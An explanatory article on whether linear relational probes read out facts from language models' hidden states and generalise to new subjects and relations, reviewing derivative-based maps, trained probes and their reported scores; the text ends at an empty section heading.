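# Do linear relational probes in language models generalise to new entities and new relations?

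## What is a linear relational probe, and what can it be asked to generalise to?

A linear relational probe is a simple mathematical map that reads a fact about a person, place or thing out of a language model's internal state. Researchers fit the map to examples of one kind of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, and then test it on a musician outside the examples. If the map returns the right instrument, that is evidence that the model holds facts of this kind in a regular form that one formula can read. If it works only for the musicians in the examples, it may just be a record of them. Fitting a probe requires access to a model's internal states, so nearly all the evidence comes from openly released models with about 1 to 30 billion parameters.

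### Triples, hidden states and the map

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). A language model receives the text "Miles Davis plays the" as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called the token's hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the decoder head compares the final token's hidden state with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary (the output embeddings) and turns the results into probabilities. The model's answer is the most probable token, in this case "trumpet".

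A name usually takes up several tokens, and the model has processed the whole name only at the last one. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the hidden state at that token, at a chosen layer, as the subject representation, *s*. By the middle layers, the model has added much of its stored information about Miles Davis to this vector, including his instrument and his birth in Alton, Illinois. The words "plays the" determine which of these facts the model produces next.

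Inside the model, the route from *s* to the answer runs through many more layers and is highly non-linear. A relational probe replaces that route with one step:

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *W* is a matrix, *b* is a constant vector, and *o* is the final hidden state from which the decoder head reads the object. Multiplying by *W* is linear, and adding *b* makes the map affine, although the literature often calls both versions linear. The same *W* and *b* serve every subject of the relation. The map should produce a state that the decoder head turns into "trumpet" when given the vector for Miles Davis, and "tuba" when given the vector for Carol Jantsch. Because *b* is the same for both musicians, the difference between these outputs must come from the subject term, *Ws*.

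The anchor contributes more for some relations than for others. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) compares the affine map with a purely linear one, *Ws*, on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the linear map reproduced the model's own answer 90% of the time and the affine map 95%. On the remaining relations, which concerned word meanings and encyclopedic facts, the linear map did so 40% of the time and the affine map 61%.

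### The original method and its tests

Treating a relation as a matrix predates today's language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) used no text, only triples of arbitrary symbols (concept, relation, concept). Their method learned a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation, so that multiplying the first concept's vector by the matrix gave a vector close to the second concept's. The purpose was to infer missing facts. *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* gives the example of a family in which Alberto's father is Pietro and Pietro's brother is Giovanni, from which the system should infer that Giovanni is Alberto's uncle.

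In their simplest task, the concepts are the digits 0 to 9, and the relations are nine operations, from −4 to +4, that wrap around at ten. One can solve this by hand in two dimensions by placing the digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and making each operation a rotation. The digit 4 is then at 144 degrees, and +3 rotates it by 108 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. The method learned an equivalent solution, with the digits in a different order around the circle. After training on 70 of the 90 possible triples, it completed all 90 correctly.

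Training could not simply minimise the distance between the predicted vector *Ra* and the correct vector *b* (in this notation *R* is the relation's matrix, *a* the first concept and *b* the second). All the vectors and matrices would have shrunk to zero, where every distance is zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximised the probability of the correct concept against all the others:

P(*b* | *Ra*) = exp(−‖*Ra* − *b*‖²) / Σ exp(−‖*Ra* − *v*‖²)

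The sum is over the vectors *v* of all known concepts. The value is high only when *Ra* is near the right concept and further from the wrong ones, which keeps the concepts apart.

The harder task used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 kinship relations and 112 triples. When 12 triples were left out of training, the system completed all of them. In one case, the researchers removed both triples about Colin's aunts, and the system still named both aunts, using what the other triples implied about Colin's place in the tree and about the relation "aunt". Earlier neural networks typically made one or two errors with only four triples left out. *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* describes an improved training procedure that generally completed all 112 triples after training on 84. On a number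 task that was larger and had no wrap-around, it completed all 430 triples after training on 143.

These tests left out facts, but every person and every relation still appeared somewhere in training. The method can't handle a concept or relation with no training triples, as Paccanaro and Hinton note in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, because nothing determines its vector or matrix. They also measured how many triples a new concept or relation needs. After training on the numbers 1 to 15 without 10, they added the single triple (10, +1, 11), which was enough to place 10 correctly and answer every other question about it. New relations needed more. In the two-dimensional number task, learning the matrix for −2 usually took four triples if everything else could adjust and six if everything else stayed fixed. On a real family tree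 of 49 people, which needed more dimensions, learning a new relation took a very large number of triples.

The method learns new concepts more easily than new relations because a concept in *n* dimensions has only *n* numbers to learn, while a relation has *n*². Paccanaro and Hinton suggested building every relation matrix as a weighted sum of a few shared basis matrices, so that the method would only have to learn the weights for a new relation.

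A language model removes one of these obstacles because it computes a vector for any name in its input, including names not used to fit the probe. The probe can therefore be applied to a new subject without further training. For a new relation, *W* and *b* must still be obtained in some way.

### The kinds of probe in use today

Hernandez and colleagues compute *W* and *b* from the model's derivatives and average them over a few example subjects. The derivatives measure how the output state changes when the subject representation changes slightly. They reused the name linear relational embedding for this map, and in recent work the abbreviation LRE usually refers to it.

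The more familiar method is to train an affine map on pairs of subject representations and output states, choosing the *W* and *b* that predict the output states with the smallest error. This takes many examples unless something else restricts the map. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, *W* has almost 17 million entries, while eight example subjects provide fewer than 33,000 output values to fit them to.

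A classifier over a fixed set of answers is much smaller, since it needs only one row of weights and one constant per answer. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) use this design in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. Their classifiers take whole sentences as input, and one classifies a sentence's tense as "past", "present" or "future". They train it to match the probabilities that the language model gives those three words when prompted for the sentence's tense.

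Another kind of probe classifies the relation between two entities instead of predicting the object. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) apply such a probe just before the model writes the second entity in a sentence. Its inputs are the contributions of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. With five examples for each of five relations, the probe was right about 90% to 91% of the time on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, where chance is 20%. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the researchers kept only what the heads carried over from the first entity's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from the rest of the sentence, as one would expect if the subject representation holds many facts at once.

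### Levels of test

"Generalisation" can refer to tests of very different difficulty. The table below lists them from easy to hard, using invented people. Suppose the fitting data contain the triples (Ilse Varga, plays the instrument, cello), (Tom Okoro, plays the instrument, flute) and (Ilse Varga, is a citizen of, Hungary), and the instrument relation is always worded "[name] plays the".

| What is new | Invented test fact | What a correct answer requires |
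|---|---|---|
| The subject | (Nora Feld, plays the instrument, cello) | Choosing among objects from the fitting data |
| The subject and the object | (Paul Brandt, plays the instrument, oboe) | Reaching an object that no fitted example had |
| The wording | "The instrument Nora Feld performs on is the" cello | A map that does not depend on one phrase |
| The relation, which shares a property with a fitted one | (Nora Feld, has as mother tongue, Hungarian) | Possibly only her country, which citizenship also reflects |
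| The relation, which resembles no fitted one | (Nora Feld, has as birth year, 1961) | A way to read facts that no fitted relation involved |

Most studies test new subjects with a subject-disjoint split, in which no subject appears in both the fitting data and the test data, though objects may. If the relation is which instrument a person plays, a probe can then score well by classifying people into a few instruments that were in the fitting data. If most of the people play the cello, even always answering "cello" will score fairly well.

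Some probes cannot return a new object by construction. A classifier over a fixed set of answers cannot return "oboe" if the set does not include it. An affine map that feeds the decoder head has the whole vocabulary available, but its output must still decode to the right word when that word was not used to fit the map.

Experiments on new wording usually fit a new map for each phrase, so they do not show whether a map from one phrase works for another. Hernandez and colleagues fitted maps for four ways of asking for a country's capital, and the maps matched GPT-J's answers 84% to 87% of the time, which shows that the method is not sensitive to phrasing. Valer and colleagues varied the phrasing of two of their four queries. They asked which language a sentence is in using prompts in four languages, and whether a statement is true using three sets of answer words. On the truth question, results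 were stable for Llama-3.1-8B but varied substantially for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. A strict transfer test would keep *W* and *b* fixed and compare the map's output with the model's answer to the new phrase.

A held-out relation, meaning one that contributed no triples to the fitting, poses a different problem because the formula *Ws* + *b* has no input for the relation. Researchers can apply a map fitted on one relation to the subjects of another and score it on the second relation's objects (cross-evaluation), build a system that produces a map from a description of the relation, or use a probe whose answer has the same form for every relation, such as "true" or "false". How to interpret a success depends on whether the new relation shares a property with a fitted one. For example, a map for citizenship that extracts a person's country may do well on mother tongue without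 containing anything about languages.

### New to the probe and new to the model

In every row of the table, "new" means new to the probe. The language model's training data may mention the subject thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues score a map only on facts that the model produces correctly when prompted. GPT-J did so for about half of their 11,089 facts. Xia and Kalita apply the same filter and also exclude from the test the word pairs used to build the map.

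This filter is reasonable if the question is how a model retrieves what it knows, since a probe cannot retrieve a fact that the model lacks. It also limits what a success can mean. When a map fitted without Miles Davis returns "trumpet" for him, the model has already learned that fact from its training text. The result shows that the fact is encoded in the same place as the facts about other musicians, not that the model or the probe has inferred anything new about him.

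For Colin's aunts, by contrast, the facts that Paccanaro and Hinton removed were missing from the whole system, including the procedure that produced Colin's vector, and the answer had to follow from other facts. In that respect their small experiment of 2000 was a harder test than most current probing studies, though having Colin himself in the training data made it easier. A person absent from the training data of both the probe and the model, such as Nora Feld, would be a harder test than either that experiment or those studies. The model would still compute a hidden state for her name, but that state could reflect little beyond what can be inferred from the name.

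### Faithfulness and truth

The standard score for an LRE is faithfulness, the share of test subjects for which the map and the model have the same most probable token. For each subject, this means comparing the top token of *D*(*Ws* + *b*) with that of *D* applied to the model's real output state, where *D* is the decoder head. Hernandez and colleagues compare only the first token of the object, so a longer answer counts as a match if its first token matches.

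A probe is judged against the model's answers, which can be wrong. If the model answers that Miles Davis played the guitar, a faithful probe returns "guitar". For facts that have passed the filter, the model's answer is the true one, so scoring the probe against the model or against the truth gives the same result. Without the filter the two scores can differ widely, so Valer and colleagues report them separately. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether sentences were subjective or objective, and its answers scored 0.63 against the true labels on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Always giving the more common label would have scored 0.64. A probe on the model's middle layer still reached 0.88 against the model's own answers, so it had recovered a judgement that the model makes fairly consistently but often gets wrong.

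A probe can also be right when the model's output is false. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence a third time. They chose facts that GPT-J answers correctly without the false statements, but its top answer was true in 2% of the 11,891 prompts that included them. The LRE for the relation, applied to hidden states at the last mention of the subject, gave the true object as its top answer in 54% of the prompts. Most of those correct answers count as failures under the definition of faithfulness, because they differ from the model's output.

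## Does a map estimated from eight examples work for new subjects?

In roughly half of the relations researchers have tested, a map built from eight examples works for most new subjects. Hernandez and colleagues showed this in a paper released in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The map's predictions matched GPT-J's for more than 90% of new subjects on the best relations and fewer than 10% on the worst. Many later studies reuse their method, dataset or scores.

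### From derivatives to a map

GPT-J turns the subject representation *s* into the final hidden state *o* through a computation *F*, so *o* = *F*(*s*). *F* includes the effect of the prompt's other words, such as "plays the".

Hernandez and colleagues start from one example subject, such as Cat Stevens, with representation *s*₀. They run the model to obtain *F*(*s*₀) and compute the Jacobian *J*, the matrix of the derivatives of *F* at that point. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number of the output changes as the *j*th number of the subject representation increases. For a subject whose representation is close to that of Cat Stevens, the output is approximately

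*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀)

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of *F*, which approximates the function by its tangent at *s*₀. Multiplying out gives *Js* plus the constant *F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀, so the expansion is an affine map, *Ws* + *b*.

A tangent taken at one guitarist may be a poor guide to a tuba player. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation for eight subjects and average the results:

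*W* = mean of *J*ᵢ

*b* = mean of [*F*(*s*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ]

The averages are good estimates if the model's computation is nearly affine and its deviations from an affine map cancel out across subjects. The faithfulness score is meant to test whether this holds for a given relation.

When they computed the derivatives for one musician, they began the prompt with completed sentences about the other seven. This makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with some other plausible word. They used eight examples because that was the most that fit on one graphics card, and for most relations the scores began to level off after five.

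Eight examples can be enough because each Jacobian is the same size as *W* and so gives a complete estimate of it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted LREs to GPT-J and to two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They found that examples a model answered wrongly worked as well for fitting as examples it answered correctly. This makes sense if the map describes the model's computation, which is much the same whether or not the answer is true.

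### Why the map needs a scaling factor

The averaged Jacobian predicts changes in the output that are too small. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size and so discards information about their length. To measure the shortfall, they took pairs of subjects and added up the model's derivatives along the straight line from one to the other. The change was about 2.5 times as large as *W* predicts for the sport a person plays, and about 4.2 times as large for a country's capital. They therefore multiply *W* by a constant, β, that is greater than 1:

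*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rewrite the map in a way that shows what β does:

*o* ≈ mean of *F*(*s*ᵢ) + β × mean of [*J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)]

The anchor is now the average output state over the eight examples, which is the same for every subject. The subject term depends on how the new subject differs from the examples. Rohweder and colleagues get this form by also applying β inside the constant, whereas Hernandez and colleagues leave *b* unscaled. The two versions agree when β is 1. In both, the outputs for two subjects *s* and *s*′ differ by β*W*(*s* − *s*′), so a small β makes the outputs for all subjects nearly equal.

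For example, suppose the eight examples are mostly guitarists and the decoder head, applied to the anchor, gives guitar a score of 5, trumpet 4 and tuba 2. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity we assume that the subject term adds directly to them.

| Subject | Subject term before scaling (trumpet, guitar, tuba) | Scores with β = 1 | Scores with β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | +0.6, −0.2, −0.1 | 4.6, **4.8**, 1.9 | **5.35**, 4.55, 1.78 |
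| Carol Jantsch | +0.1, −0.4, +1.2 | 4.1, **4.6**, 3.2 | 4.23, 4.10, **4.70** |
| Jimi Hendrix | −0.3, +0.5, −0.2 | 3.7, **5.5**, 1.8 | 3.33, **6.13**, 1.55 |

With β = 1, the map returns "guitar" for all three musicians. Each subject term favours the right instrument, but the anchor's bias towards guitar is larger than the differences between the subjects. With β = 2.25, all three answers are correct.

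A very large β causes the opposite problem. Suppose "jazz" scores only 1 in the anchor, because it isn't an instrument, but gains 1.5 from the subject term for Miles Davis. Once β exceeds about 3.3, "jazz" overtakes "trumpet", and the map returns a word that is associated with Davis but doesn't answer the question.

The scores for GPT-J follow this pattern. At β = 0 the subject has no influence, so the map gives one fixed answer per relation, yet faithfulness still averages 17% across the relations. It rises to 43% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.25, then falls to 52% at β = 5. Hernandez and colleagues use 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, but no single value suits all data. Xia and Kalita found that 7 worked best for the same model on their own word pairs, and Merullo and colleagues chose a separate β for each relation.

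### The relations and the test

The dataset has 47 relations. Hernandez and colleagues took the factual ones from Wikidata, an open database, and CounterFact, an existing collection of facts, and wrote the others themselves. The commonsense relations include the colour of a fruit and the tool for a task, and the linguistic ones include the past tense of a verb. The bias relations record stereotypes, such as the gender people associate with an occupation.

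| Category | Relations | Facts | Facts GPT-J gets right | Relations with faithfulness above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | 7 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | 5 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | 4 |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | 6 |

The last column counts the 46 relations for which the paper lists a score; the missing one is a bias relation.

For each relation, the researchers drew eight examples at random, built the map from them, and tested it on the remaining subjects for which GPT-J gave the right answer. They did this 24 times with different draws and averaged the scores. Some test sets are very small. The capital relation has 24 countries, so each draw leaves 16 for testing, and one error changes that draw's score by about 6 percentage points.

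The main experiments used GPT-J and were repeated on the smaller, older GPT-2-XL and the larger LLaMA-13B. Relations that scored high on GPT-J tended to score high on the other two, with rank correlations of 0.85 for GPT-2-XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B. The correlation between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B was lower, at 0.58.

### Faithfulness on new subjects

Faithfulness on GPT-J exceeded 60% for 22 of the 46 relations. The table gives a selection, with the standard deviation over the random draws.

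| Relation | Facts | Different objects | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 68 | 57 | 98% ± 1 |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 76 | 95% ± 3 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 24 | 88% ± 7 |
| Sport a person plays | 318 | 5 | 76% ± 6 |
| Person's native language | 919 | 30 | 65% ± 16 |
| Instrument a person plays | 513 | 6 | 59% ± 10 |
| Person's occupation | 821 | 31 | 49% ± 8 |
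| Country of a landmark | 836 | 91 | 36% ± 6 |
| Company headquarters | 674 | 163 | 21% ± 6 |
| Person's mother | 994 | 962 | 14% ± 4 |
| Company CEO | 298 | 287 | 6% ± 3 |

The figure of "almost half" depends heavily on which relations the dataset includes. Only 7 of the 26 factual relations exceeded 60%, against 15 of the 20 others with a listed score. Four of those seven have fewer than 25 facts each. The scoring rule favours a fifth, the university a person attended, because many of the correct answers begin with "University". The other two, native language and sport, are the only factual relations with hundreds of subjects on which the map exceeded 60%. The eight-example map therefore failed more often than it succeeded on facts about named people and organisations, which are what researchers usually have in mind when they ask what a model knows.

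Some of the successes involve new objects as well as new subjects. Each of the 24 countries has a different capital, so an 88% match means that the map usually produced a capital that was not among the eight used to build it. The same is true of the past tenses, since each of the 76 verbs has a different one. Copying the verb would not be enough to succeed there, and in their own tests on GPT-J, Xia and Kalita found that the map consistently ranked the correct form of a word above its bare stem.

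Relations with few objects are a weaker test. The instrument relation has only six objects for 513 people, so eight random examples may well include most of the objects.

The maps gave similar results whether the subject representation came from a full prompt, which included the relation's wording, or from a prompt containing only the subject's name. On a second kind of misleading prompt, which stated a falsehood and told the model to repeat it exactly, the maps gave the true object in 63% of cases, compared with 3% for GPT-J itself. These results suggest that the subject representation usually contains the fact, whether or not the prompt calls for it.

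The clearest failure is the company CEO relation. No method Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% at any layer, even though they report that GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly (a table in their appendix gives an average of 90). Other relations whose objects are names of people or companies also scored poorly. They concluded that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear procedure for these relations, perhaps because there are too many possible objects to encode linearly at one layer. Their experiment could not establish this, because averaging eight Jacobians could miss an affine map that exists. Later work with trained probes has revised the conclusion.

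### Comparison with simpler maps

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four alternatives, each of which removes something from the method:

- The identity baseline sends *s* straight to the decoder head. It would succeed if the subject representation already pointed to the answer without any transformation.
- The translation baseline adds a constant vector to *s*, equal to the average difference between output and subject states over the eight examples. It has no matrix.
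- The regression baseline fits an affine map to the eight pairs of subject and output states, without using derivatives.
- The last baseline applies the LRE method to the subject's token embedding, the vector for the token before the first layer has processed it.

The full LRE was the most faithful in all four categories. It beat the embedding baseline, which shows that the map depends on what the early layers add to the subject representation, not just on how a name is spelled. It also beat regression, which shows that using derivatives helps when examples are scarce. This comparison does not show how regression would perform with hundreds of examples, which would be a fairer test of whether a linear map exists.

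Hernandez and colleagues took the poor results of the identity and translation baselines to mean that both the matrix and the constant are necessary. Xia and Kalita found that whether both are needed depends on the relation. They tested the plural of nouns and the typical colour of things in several languages on Llama-7b. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For colours, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map 70%, while adding only a constant vector to the subject representation scored 45%. When the constant accounts for this much of the full map's score, a high score is weaker evidence that the matrix extracts the right information from individual subjects.

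### The choice of layer

Hernandez and colleagues searched for the best layer separately for each relation. GPT-J has 28 layers, and their selections range from the token embedding to layer 11. They chose layer 3 for capitals, layer 11 for past tenses, and the token embedding for the gender associated with a first name. The gender map therefore works without any processing of the name by the model's layers.

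The choice of layer matters because faithfulness can change sharply with depth. For the sport a person plays, the map worked well from layer 7 to layer 17, and then its faithfulness collapsed. The researchers suggest that the hidden state holds information about the person in the middle layers, but that information used to predict the next word replaces it in the later layers.

They tested this explanation by changing the prompt. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the word after the name is "plays", and predicting it does not require the sport. They then removed the relation words, leaving only names and sports: "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". Here the next word is the sport itself, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers instead of falling. The result fits the explanation, and it also means that the best layer depends partly on the wording of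 the prompt.

### Using the map to change the model's answer

A map could match the model's answers by reading information that the model holds but does not use. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose the aim is to make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. They take the output state *o*′ that the model produces for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and the output state *o* for Davis. If the map is right, the change to the subject representation that turns one output into the other is

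Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

They add Δ*s* to Davis's representation at the last token of his name, at one layer, and run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if the model's most probable token is now "guitar". They call the share of successful edits *causality*.

An exact inverse of *W* works badly. If *W* shrinks an input direction to a hundredth of its size, the inverse magnifies that direction a hundredfold, along with any error in it. The researchers therefore invert *W* only in the directions in which it acts most strongly. The number of directions, tuned for each relation, ranges from 17 to 243.

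Averaged over all relations, 81% of the edits succeeded. As an upper bound, the researchers replaced Davis's representation entirely with Cat Stevens's. The calculated edit performed about as well as this replacement on the relations they examined. The edited model also generated fluent text. When they changed the creator of Siri from Apple to Google, GPT-J described Siri's success within Google Maps.

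Edits succeeded more often than the map predicted answers correctly. For company CEO, 31% of edits succeeded, while the map predicted 6% of answers correctly. Editing is easier in one respect, because the target state *o*′ comes from the model's own computation for another subject. The map only has to supply a direction that leads towards *o*′, whereas for faithfulness it must produce the right output by itself.

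Across relations, causality and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.84 on GPT-J, but this is a best case that depends on how the researchers tuned the method. They chose the layer and the number of directions that gave the most successful edits, and they chose β = 2.25 because it gave the best agreement between the two scores. The edits also omit β, which makes them 2.25 times as large as an exact inversion of the scaled map would be. The correlation was 0.58 with β = 1, and 0.74 with β = 2.25 and the other settings tuned for faithfulness instead. These correlations are still substantial, so relations with faithful maps tend to be the ones that the maps can edit.

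Part of the disagreement between the two scores may arise because the edit changes the name's representation at only one layer, so later tokens can still draw on unedited versions from earlier layers. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, avoided this by editing the subject at every layer. They also used the inverted map to classify new subjects. For the relation between cities and countries, for example, they computed a direction for each country in the space of subject representations, then assigned a new city to the country whose direction best matched its representation. On Llama-2-7B, with 20 examples per map, this gave the right object for 81% of test subjects on average, against 73% for a standard linear classifier. Every object in the test had at least one training example, so the result does not show whether the method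 works for new objects.

### What the scores leave open

The best layer differs between relations, so a researcher who wants a map for a new relation needs, besides the eight examples, further subjects with known answers to choose the layer. Scoring the map on those same subjects is likely to give too high a score. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own figures, because they chose the layer and β using the subjects they scored.

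Scoring only the first token treats different answers as the same if they begin with the same token. The names of the 287 CEOs in the dataset have only 208 different first tokens under GPT-J's tokeniser. Agreement can also be uninformative when the model's predictions vary little, because a model that predicts the same token very often is easy to match. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness for this reason. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which applied the faithfulness test to four newer models, notes the same risk when the model and the map both output a default token.

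The test leaves out facts that GPT-J gets wrong, and GPT-J named the right mother for only about 183 of 994 people. These people are probably better known than the rest. The map's faithfulness of 14% applies only to this group, and the experiment does not measure how the map behaves on the other 800 or so.

Tests on other models gave broadly similar results. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tested the method with five examples per relation on Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 of the 26 factual relations, compared with 11 for Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size, and 13 in the GPT-J results. The failures were again on relations with many different objects.

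Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on OLMo-3-7B, using 28 relations from the dataset whose subjects are named entities. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for 17 of them, compared with 10 of the same 28 for GPT-J. It rose from 59% to 89% for instruments and from 44% to 89% for the country of a city. Some of the gain may come from the newer model and some from choosing β separately for each relation, using the same subjects that were scored. The weakest relations did not improve. The map matched the model for 7% of fathers, 7% of mothers and 5% of CEOs.

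## Do probes trained on many entities do better on new ones?

An LRE, which is built from a few derivatives, can fail on new subjects where a trained probe succeeds, so a low LRE score is weak evidence that a model does not encode a relation linearly. A trained probe that works on new subjects shows that a suitable linear map exists. If the probe also fails despite plenty of training data, a non-linear encoding becomes more likely.

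### A probe aimed at the output embedding

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 42 relations on five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to test a theory that a subject's vector contains a separate, linearly readable part for each relation. The data cover 4,610 people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. Claude, Anthropic's language model, compiled the facts, with instructions to prefer well-known entities and to skip any entity if it was unsure of any attribute.

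Each probe is an affine map from the subject representation to *d*, the output embedding of the object's first token. For a trumpeter, *d* is the vector that the decoder head stores for "trumpet". Training minimises

loss = 1 − cos(*Ws* + *b*, *d*)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so only the direction of the probe's output matters. When the researchers used squared error, which also depends on length, the outputs shrank. To score a probe, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by how similar its output embedding was to the probe's output.

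An LRE instead approximates the model's final hidden state. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their own target as more demanding, but it is easier in one respect, because every trumpeter has the same target vector, while the model's final hidden state varies between trumpeters.

Several hundred subjects are too few to determine a full matrix, so the researchers build *W* from two smaller matrices that limit it to rank 512, which means it can use at most 512 independent directions of the subject representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cuts the number of entries from almost 17 million to about 4.2 million. The training set for people (80% of the 866 in the data) supplies only about 2.8 million target numbers, so a probe could still fit it without learning anything general. The test of generalisation therefore uses the other 20% of people, who do not appear in training.

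### Scores on new subjects

The main score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Each test subject gets a score of 1 divided by the correct token's position in the probe's ranking, and the MRR is the average of these scores. If the correct tokens for three musicians rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Hits@1, the share of subjects whose correct token ranks first, is 0.33 here. The MRR is never lower than Hits@1 because it also gives partial credit when the correct token ranks below first.

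The table shows averages over the five models. "Layer 0" is the token embedding of the name.

| Category | Entities | Relations | MRR at layer 0 | MRR at best layer | Hits@1 at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 1,312 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Programming languages | 328 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
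| Films | 442 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The majority baseline is a better comparison than a random choice from the vocabulary, which would be right only about once in 100,000 times. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the probes substantially exceed the majority baseline, but they don't give its value for these five categories. For people, the MRR is already 0.44 at layer 0, before the model has done any processing. Some of that may come from the spelling of names, and some from common answers, which the constant *b* can supply for every subject. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is therefore a better guide to what the model's layers add than 0.69 alone.

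The researchers repeated the test on T-REx, an existing dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts in Wikidata. This time they kept only facts for which the first token of the correct answer was among the model's three most probable. On three models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the probes' top token was correct for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for the majority baseline. The probes were right about 85% of the time on the languages a person speaks, but only 30% to 42% on genre and place of birth.

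These results weaken the earlier conclusion of Hernandez and colleagues that relations with low LRE scores are probably non-linear, but they do not cover the relations on which the LRE did worst, which were company CEOs and people's mothers and fathers. Ravfogel and colleagues collected the names of parents and spouses but left them out of the final list of relations for people, and the list for companies did not include CEOs. The study includes other relations whose objects are people's names, such as a building's architect or a film's director, but the paper gives only category averages for them, so it remains unclear how well a trained probe handles such relations.

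Some of the probes' errors may also come from facts that the models never learned. In the main dataset, the researchers scored the probes against the documented facts and do not mention excluding those a model had not learned. They removed this uncertainty in a smaller experiment by training a one-layer model with 7.3 million parameters on sentences stating the same facts. The model learned to complete 99.4% of the sentences correctly. For new subjects, probes correctly predicted 71% of the objects from the averaged token embeddings of the subject's name, and 52% after the layer had processed them. In a similar experiment with a tokeniser that gave every entity a single token, the probes predicted over 97% correctly. At least in this small model, much of the shortfall came from how the tokeniser divided the names, not from facts the model had failed to learn.

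### Whether the objects were new as well

All these tests use new subjects, but none separately measures performance on new objects, meaning answers that did not occur in training. Such answers will be rare for gender or century of birth but common for a building's architect. Ravfogel and colleagues combine both kinds of case in one score.

Their probe could in principle return an object it never saw in training, because it outputs a vector that they compare with the whole vocabulary. One could test this by training the probe without anyone born in Lyon and then checking whether it returns "Lyon" for those people. None of the studies in this section does this for factual relations.

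Scoring only the first token makes the question harder to answer. Four of the nine building relations have numbers as objects, including the year of completion and the height in metres. Qwen's tokenisers split numbers into single digits, so almost all years may begin with the same token, and a probe can predict that token correctly without predicting the right year. This may be why Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, scored higher on buildings than Llama-3.1-8B, with an MRR of 0.58 compared with 0.55. The gap was larger at layer 0, where the scores were 0.48 and 0.31.

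### Trained probes still work in late layers

The score rises through the middle of the network and then levels off. According to the paper, the best layer is roughly 50% to 80% of the way through, and on T-REx the score peaked at about 75% in all three models. In the full results for the main dataset, however, only 4 of the 25 combinations of model and category peak between 50% and 80%, while 16 peak later, including 11 at the final layer.

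The LRE's performance on the sport relation, by contrast, collapsed in the later layers, which Hernandez and colleagues attributed to other information replacing the facts about the person. Results from trained probes suggest that much of the information about the person is still there. Another explanation is that the LRE relies on a Jacobian, which measures an effect that has to pass through the attention heads of later layers to reach the end of the prompt. Few such layers remain near the top of the network, and none remain at the final layer, where the derivative is therefore zero whatever the vector contains. A trained probe can still read information that the rest of the computation no longer uses.

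### A direct comparison with the LRE

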